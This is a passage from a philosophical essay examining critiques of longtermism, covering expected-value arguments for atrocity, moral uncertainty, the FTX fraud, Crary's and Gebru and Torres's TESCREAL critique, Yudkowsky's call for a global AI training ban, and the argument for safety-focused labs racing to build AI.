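This makes the ban on atrocity depend on facts about human psychology and on how schemes tend to turn out. Yudkowsky accepted this, and declined to say that a well-designed AI without human biases would have to refuse to kill one person to save five. Torres's complaint about Beckstead's passage also applies here: a theory seems to have gone wrong if only practical facts keep it from endorsing something monstrous.

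The size of the future doesn't determine whether a violent scheme would raise or lower the risk of extinction. Suppose a scheme has a 40% chance of cutting that risk by one in a million and a 60% chance of raising it by the same amount. On the main estimate, the expected result is 2 × 10¹⁷ lives lost. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would be that many lives saved. The case for the scheme therefore depends on whether the schemer can tell which probabilities are right, and Yudkowsky argues that he can't. That is a strong reason for humans to follow the rule without exceptions, but it won't restrain someone who thinks his own judgement is an exception.

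### Giving several moral theories a say

Few people are certain which moral theory is true, so a longtermist who finds utilitarianism plausible might still avoid atrocities because most other theories condemn them. But this depends on how they combine the theories.

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord defend treating moral uncertainty like other kinds of uncertainty where the theories allow it. You multiply how strongly each theory favours or opposes an act by your confidence in that theory, then add up the results. Suppose you are 10% confident in utilitarianism and 90% confident in a theory on which killing one person is as bad as losing 100 lives. Suppose also that killing a million people would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million.

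Under the second theory, the killings are a loss of 100 million lives, or 90 million when weighted by your 90% confidence in that theory. On the cautious figure, the act is a net gain of 99 million lives under utilitarianism, or 9.9 million when weighted by your 10% confidence in it, so you should refuse. On the main estimate, the utilitarian gain is about 10¹⁸ lives, or 10¹⁷ when weighted, so you should go ahead, even if your confidence in utilitarianism were only one in a billion.

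Greaves and Ord found a similar effect in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017), where the total utilitarian ranking of outcomes comes to dominate as populations grow. An absolute ban causes the opposite problem, because if a theory treats killing as infinitely bad, even the slightest confidence in that theory outweighs everything else.

Some methods avoid this. You could follow the theory you find most likely. You could rescale the theories so that each has the same overall spread of values across the options, as MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest when the theories share no common scale. Or you could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to your confidence in it. If the only options are to kill or refrain, the first two methods follow the 90% theory however many future people there are.

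They would also let someone who was 60% confident in utilitarianism act on it alone. A moral parliament might do better, because the minority's delegates could trade votes to block killings. Still, moral uncertainty mainly restrains people who already have serious doubts about consequentialism.

### Whether the charge proves too much

Leaders have long justified killing innocent people for a greater good without appealing to longtermism. Allied commanders bombed cities in the Second World War partly to try to end the war sooner, and nuclear states threaten to kill tens of millions of people to keep the peace. A government that considered only people alive today could still face a pandemic in which breaking a serious moral constraint would save far more lives than would be lost as a result. If longtermism is discredited because people could use it to justify such acts, then caring about wars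 and pandemics seems to be discredited too.

In the table, though, replacing the 8 billion people alive today with 10²⁴ future lives shrinks the reduction in risk needed to justify a million killings from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 10¹⁸. Nobody could ever check a claim to have reduced the risk of extinction by 1 in 10¹⁸. If a general says that bombing a city will save 100,000 soldiers, by contrast, other people can examine the plan, and historians can later show that he was wrong. So the charge is not unique to longtermism, but the largest estimates make a bad excuse much harder to refute. Longtermists who rely on large risks to people alive today are in roughly the same position as everyone else.

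### The FTX fraud

Sam Bankman-Fried's case is some evidence about whether stated limits restrain people in practice. He went into finance to earn money to give away and later founded FTX, which collapsed in November 2022.

Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm Alameda, pleaded guilty and later testified against him in October 2023. She said that he called himself a utilitarian and thought that attempts to justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" within utilitarianism didn't work. According to her, the only rule that mattered to him was to do whatever would maximize utility. She said that working with him made her more willing to lie and steal over time.

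Ellison was a cooperating witness with a reason to spread the blame, but Bankman-Fried had said similar things about risk in public. In a 2022 podcast, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a repeated bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it, and he was willing to keep playing. After ten rounds, the expected value would be 22% higher, but the chance that anything was left would be about 1 in 840.

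The jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. Neumeister (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* that Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. Kaplan also found that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury on the witness stand.

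A federal appeals court upheld Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction in June 2026. He had argued that the jury should have heard evidence that his investments were sound and that investors would eventually get their money back. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the judges ruled that he defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money". Fraud law, at least, has a side constraint, a limit that applies even when someone expects a good outcome from breaking it. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* reports that in September he asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order.

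MacAskill, who had encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn money for charity and advised his foundation, condemned him within days of the collapse. He wrote that effective altruists had stressed honesty and common-sense moral limits for years, and that Bankman-Fried had not listened if he had misused customers' money. MacAskill cited his own book and Ord's to show that these warnings had already been published.

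Critics such as Torres saw the FTX fraud as showing where ends-justify-means reasoning leads, although Crary calls FTX a "sideshow". Defenders reply that one fraud shows little about a doctrine. Bernie Madoff ran a larger and longer one without any interest in the far future, and thousands of effective altruists have never defrauded anybody. To show that the doctrine makes people more dishonest, one would have to compare its followers with similar people in similar jobs.

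Bankman-Fried may not even have acted on the doctrine. The appeals court said he used FTX as his "personal piggy bank", spending customers' money on real estate, political contributions and investments. When the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper asked him, shortly after the collapse, whether his talk about ethics had mostly been a front, he said a lot of it was. This fits the charge that he used the doctrine as cover at least as well as the charge that it gave him licence to do wrong.

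But if Ellison's account is accurate, Bankman-Fried knew the standard utilitarian case for following rules and rejected it. His fraud backfired, as careful consequentialists would have predicted, costing his customers billions and wiping out much of the money he had promised to longtermist causes. That outcome supports the case for rules, but on her account the case failed to restrain him because he trusted his own calculations more.

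## Crary, Gebru and Torres on institutions and the race to build AI

Crary objects to how longtermists look at the world before they decide anything, so limits on their actions don't answer her objection. It would still apply to a longtermist who accepted every side constraint and never broke a law.

### Crary's objection to the detached standpoint

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary starts from a view close to Torres's, that longtermists' calculations would justify "almost any means" of reducing the risk of extinction. She grants that some longtermists oppose extreme measures but thinks they offer few safeguards against them. This adds little to Torres, whom she credits in a footnote. Greaves and MacAskill's near-absolute constraints do provide some safeguard.

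Longtermists need a common measure to compare a life today with a life in a million years. They use wellbeing, and assume that an observer with no particular standpoint could detect it and add it up. Crary's own contribution is to argue that such an observer couldn't see an injustice. To know that someone has wronged a group of people, you have to know who did what to them and how laws and institutions have kept it going, and a figure for the group's wellbeing doesn't include this.

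Suppose a chemical plant has poisoned a town's water. A donor could buy filters for the residents or fund their lawsuit against the plant, and the filters may well produce more wellbeing per dollar. But the residents have a claim against the company whatever filters cost, and if donors always buy filters, the plant can go on polluting. On Crary's view, a donor who looks only at wellbeing per dollar will miss that claim.

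This is why Crary calls fraud a "sideshow". Longtermism's rich backers made their money in an economic system that, she argues, causes much of today's suffering and endangers the future they want to protect. Longtermists encourage these backers to see themselves as saviours of humanity and don't ask whether they are complicit in that harm. Tax exemptions let the backers shape public life with money that voters could otherwise have controlled. All of this is legal, so she would have objected to FTX's gifts even if FTX had been run honestly.

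Torres objects to counting merely possible people as if they were actual ones, whereas Crary objects to counting people at all. Singer offers a compromise, arguing that helping people to escape poverty and get an education is about as likely as anything to improve the long-term future, and is worth doing anyway. That would satisfy most people who make the charge of neglect, but Crary rejects it too because, in her view, it replaces one calculation with another.

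Jeff Sebo and Singer argued in 2018 that effective altruists should take social movements seriously and can use history and political theory to judge a movement's effects. So effective altruists can reply that if EA charities have favoured whatever is easiest to measure, they have made a mistake by their own standards and can correct it.

Crary accepts in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* that this is partly right. The 2019 recommendations of Animal Charity Evaluators, a ratings group affiliated with EA, are some evidence of the mistake. Of the eight recommended organisations that dealt with farmed animals, six worked mainly on better conditions within industrial farming, and only two on changing the system. The group explained that it was more confident about short-term effects.

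But Crary doesn't think better measurement would solve the problem. A campaign against segregation tries to change what people think they owe each other, and she thinks it is confused to judge such a campaign by its causal effects, as one would judge a drug. She draws on the philosopher Philippa Foot, who held that promoting other people's wellbeing is one aim within morality, alongside others such as giving people what they are owed. On this view, when justice requires something else, neglecting wellbeing doesn't produce a morally worse result.

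Foot's view is a serious alternative to consequentialism, but it doesn't follow that consequentialists can't recognize injustice. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wrote *The Subjection of Women*. But a consequentialist can't treat an injustice as a reason that holds regardless of the overall consequences. Crary also says little about how a funder with $10 million should choose between two deserving movements without comparing what each would achieve.

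Crary is more convincing about what longtermists have written. MacAskill says in *What We Owe the Future* that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business, and then recommends donating to effective non-profits. Crary calls this empty rhetoric. That is harsh, since a well-chosen non-profit might do a good deal to put Shell out of business. Still, the remedies she finds in his book and Ord's are mostly new technology and emissions agreements, which would leave the economic system much as it is. She doesn't establish that longtermist money would otherwise have gone to the movements she favours, and some of it might have stayed in technology shares.

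### The TESCREAL paper

In an April 2026 talk, Crary argued that longtermism came before EA and originated in circles preoccupied with AI. The usual account is that Oxford philosophers inspired by Singer's work on poverty founded EA, and that longtermism grew out of it. Crary pointed out that Yudkowsky posted about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before the movement had its name, and that Ord was working with Bostrom by 2006.

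Gebru and Torres had already made a broader version of this case in their April 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. In Truthdig's public conversation *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that they coined TESCREAL because listing every affiliation of every person in the paper had become unmanageable.

The first four letters stand for visions of the future. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically enhance human beings, and the Extropians were their first organised movement. Singularitarians expect machines to improve themselves until they far surpass us, and cosmists want to spread through the universe and re-engineer it. The Rationalists, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, try to reason better. The remaining letters stand for effective altruism and longtermism.

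Gebru and Torres claim that this bundle descends from eugenics, that it drives the race to build AGI, and that its language helps the builders escape accountability. The evidence for these claims is very uneven.

Part of the history is well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Early eugenicists wanted to change the population by getting some people to have more children and others fewer. Torres argues that transhumanists kept the aim of a superior humanity and later replaced selective breeding with genetic engineering and other technologies. The links to AI are also documented. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both belonged to the Extropians' email list, and Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

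But a movement's origins are weak evidence of what it is like now. Huxley also helped found the World Wildlife Fund, and people don't think worse of it because of him. Modern transhumanists mostly want individuals to choose enhancements for themselves or their children, and coercion was among the worst features of the old eugenics. Torres replies that this "liberal eugenics" would restrict freedom in practice. That may be right, but it is a prediction about future policy, which the movement's origins can't prove.

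*The TESCREAL Bundle*, the page where Gebru's institute, DAIR, introduces the paper, goes further and says that racism, ableism and similar attitudes "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". Torres points to leading longtermists who have approvingly cited Charles Murray, a political scientist notorious for his writing on race and IQ. Those citations are evidence about the longtermists who made them, but showing that such attitudes are widespread in the movement would require a survey, or at least a comparison with other people in technology.

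The causal claim is strongest for the early companies. People who believed in AGI, and often feared it, plainly did a lot to start the race. DeepMind set out to build AGI in 2010, when most researchers considered the goal eccentric. Gebru notes that it took money from Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. After Google bought DeepMind, Musk helped found OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's staff then left to found Anthropic, which received hundreds of millions of dollars from Bankman-Fried.

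These ideas are a much poorer explanation of why the race continues. Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese laboratories have commercial and national reasons to build the most capable models they can, and would presumably carry on if every longtermist changed their mind. Commercial motives also explain much of the harm that Gebru describes. She cites Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's outputs, one of whom said that five months of the work had left him in such a state that he lost his family. Social media companies, which were not motivated by cosmism, had been outsourcing similar work for years.

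### Whether safety talk protects the companies

The claim about accountability is a version of the charge that longtermism provides cover for present harms. Gebru says that longtermists tell billionaires to put their money and intellect into saving humanity, which makes racial discrimination in their own factories look like a small concern. She also recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, when asked on CNN about her warnings on language models, said such concerns were less "existentially serious" than machines taking over.

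Hinton's remark does rank a possible catastrophe above present harms. But he had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, which makes him an odd example of someone protecting the industry.

There is better evidence that companies benefit from promises about what AGI will do. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how such talk makes the industry's present course seem inevitable. Hanna says in *The Myth of AGI* that the promise of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House passed in 2025. The Senate removed the ban by 99 to 1.

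Warnings about extinction have often led people to try to restrain AI developers. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. So the accusation fits talk of "benefiting humanity" much better than talk of "safety". A company can still use safety talk to look responsible, and Crary argues that people worried about extinction often resist regulation aimed at other harms. Testing her claim would require going through their lobbying bill by bill.

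Crary also doubts that language models could ever become agents, because an agent has to be able to step back from an impulse and ask whether to follow it. When she said this, companies were already selling models that carried out long tasks on their own. Such a model could do serious damage whether or not it has this ability.

### Replies to the acronym

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in the magazine Asterisk, Brennan thinks the label has some use. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay it have blood on their hands. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique and that intelligence descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar.

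Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share some assumptions as if they shared a creed. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Torres replies in the Truthdig conversation that "doomers" and "accelerationists" want roughly the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody. But that difference puts them on opposite sides of the main decision, whether to build AGI at all, so the label doesn't reliably predict what anyone in the bundle will do.

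James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh attack the acronym TESCREAL from the left in their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. Bungacast interviewed them about the acronym in *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). They share some of the criticisms of Silicon Valley's elites but argue that each of the philosophies in the acronym has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore. This is a good objection to treating eugenics or right-wing politics as the essence of the bundle. But it is unfair to call Gebru and Torres's account a conspiracy theory, because Bostrom's institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism openly, and people can influence each other without plotting.

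Globaia's digest of the paper includes the sensible caveat that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views described. Torres and Gebru are less careful in conversation, where they talk of "the attitude of the bundle". Brennan never addresses the paper's main historical argument, the claim about eugenics.

### Yudkowsky's call to shut it down

In March 2023 a widely publicised open letter asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that this was far too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would track every specialised chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use, lowering the cap as training methods improved.

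He wrote openly that if a country outside the agreement was building a large computing cluster, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

Torres cites the proposal as a sign of how far people will go once they think everything is at stake. Press coverage was also hostile, as in Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Crary writes that Yudkowsky wants the United States to halt AI research and bomb rogue data centres. This summary leaves out the international agreement that he put at the centre of the plan.

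His defenders say he was only describing how a treaty works. States already threaten force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and he was asking them to treat AI the same way. Brennan adds that nuclear powers have run such risks since 1945, for instance when NATO armed Ukraine, and asks how Torres would enforce the moratorium on AI research that Torres supports. Export controls and inspections are one possible answer, since very few factories make the most advanced chips, but a state could defy those measures too.

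The defence is right that Yudkowsky was proposing state action and did not license private individuals to attack anyone. But its appeal to a treaty is weaker, because the plan also covers countries that never signed, as one commenter objected in the Effective Altruism Forum's thread on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. A treaty doesn't normally bind a state that hasn't joined it, so bombing such a state would be preventive war, much like the pre-emption that Bostrom defended in 2002. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

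Whether such a strike could be justified depends mostly on how dangerous the data centre is. Suppose bombing it has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills five billion people, which amounts to 250 million expected deaths. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the strike would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 3 percentage points to save as many lives as it takes, in expectation. Yudkowsky thinks everyone will die if the work continues, so for him the case is easy even without counting future generations. Someone who thinks the data centre adds a 1% risk should oppose the strike.

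Counting 10¹⁴ future lives sharply lowers the strike's break-even probability, to 2.5 in a million, ignoring any chance that the nuclear war itself ends humanity. Almost any suspicious data centre would meet that threshold. Torres's worry therefore applies much better to a longtermist who thinks the danger is small than to Yudkowsky, who thinks it is nearly certain.

Large stakes can also make a ban on AI development seem deeply wrong. In the comments on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader argued that if only advanced AI can cure ageing, a thirty-year ban would amount to between 1.9 and 3.8 billion deaths. Each side can therefore accuse the other of mass killing, based on probabilities that nobody has measured.

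One practical objection is that a nuclear power that received such an ultimatum would probably call it blackmail, hide its data centres and work faster. Another is that if most governments were frightened enough to sign the treaty, they could first use sanctions and their control over chip supplies. Yudkowsky doesn't rule out these measures in his text, but he did tell states to fear a shooting war less than a violation of the ban.

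### The argument for building it first

Some people who fear AI conclude that they should build it. Anthropic, for example, describes its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to those who care less. At the frontier, the company can study the most capable models and influence laws and industry norms.

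This resembles MacAskill's old argument for taking a job at a harmful company, since both rest on the claim that somebody worse would otherwise do the work. But a company's decision to enter the AI race, unlike one person's decision to take a job, can change how fast everyone else builds AI.

Suppose a careless company working alone has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a careful rival with a 10% risk enters and has an even chance of winning the race to build AI, the overall risk falls to 15%. But if competition makes both companies hurry and raises each one's risk by half, to 30% and 15%, the overall risk is 22.5%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

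Gebru thinks the record supports this. She describes a cycle in which people panic about whoever is ahead and found another company to save humanity. Someone at Anthropic could reply that Google and OpenAI would have raced each other even without Anthropic, but nobody can test that.

People who share Anthropic's fears can still reject its bet. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yudkowsky fears extinction at least as much, but the ban he proposes would stop careful companies as well as careless ones.

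The bet also makes it hard for a careful company to stop. If the company must stay at the frontier to do any good, pausing on its own will always look like giving up the lead to someone worse, however dangerous its own models become. Only its own judgement that the risk has grown too large can then stop it, and a company that stands to make a great deal of money by continuing is badly placed to make that judgement.

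Yudkowsky's 2008 warning about people who sincerely seek power for everyone's good applies here at least as well as to violence. A founder's conviction that AI is safest in his hands is weak evidence that he is right. An outsider with the authority to stop the company would be a better safeguard than his sincerity.
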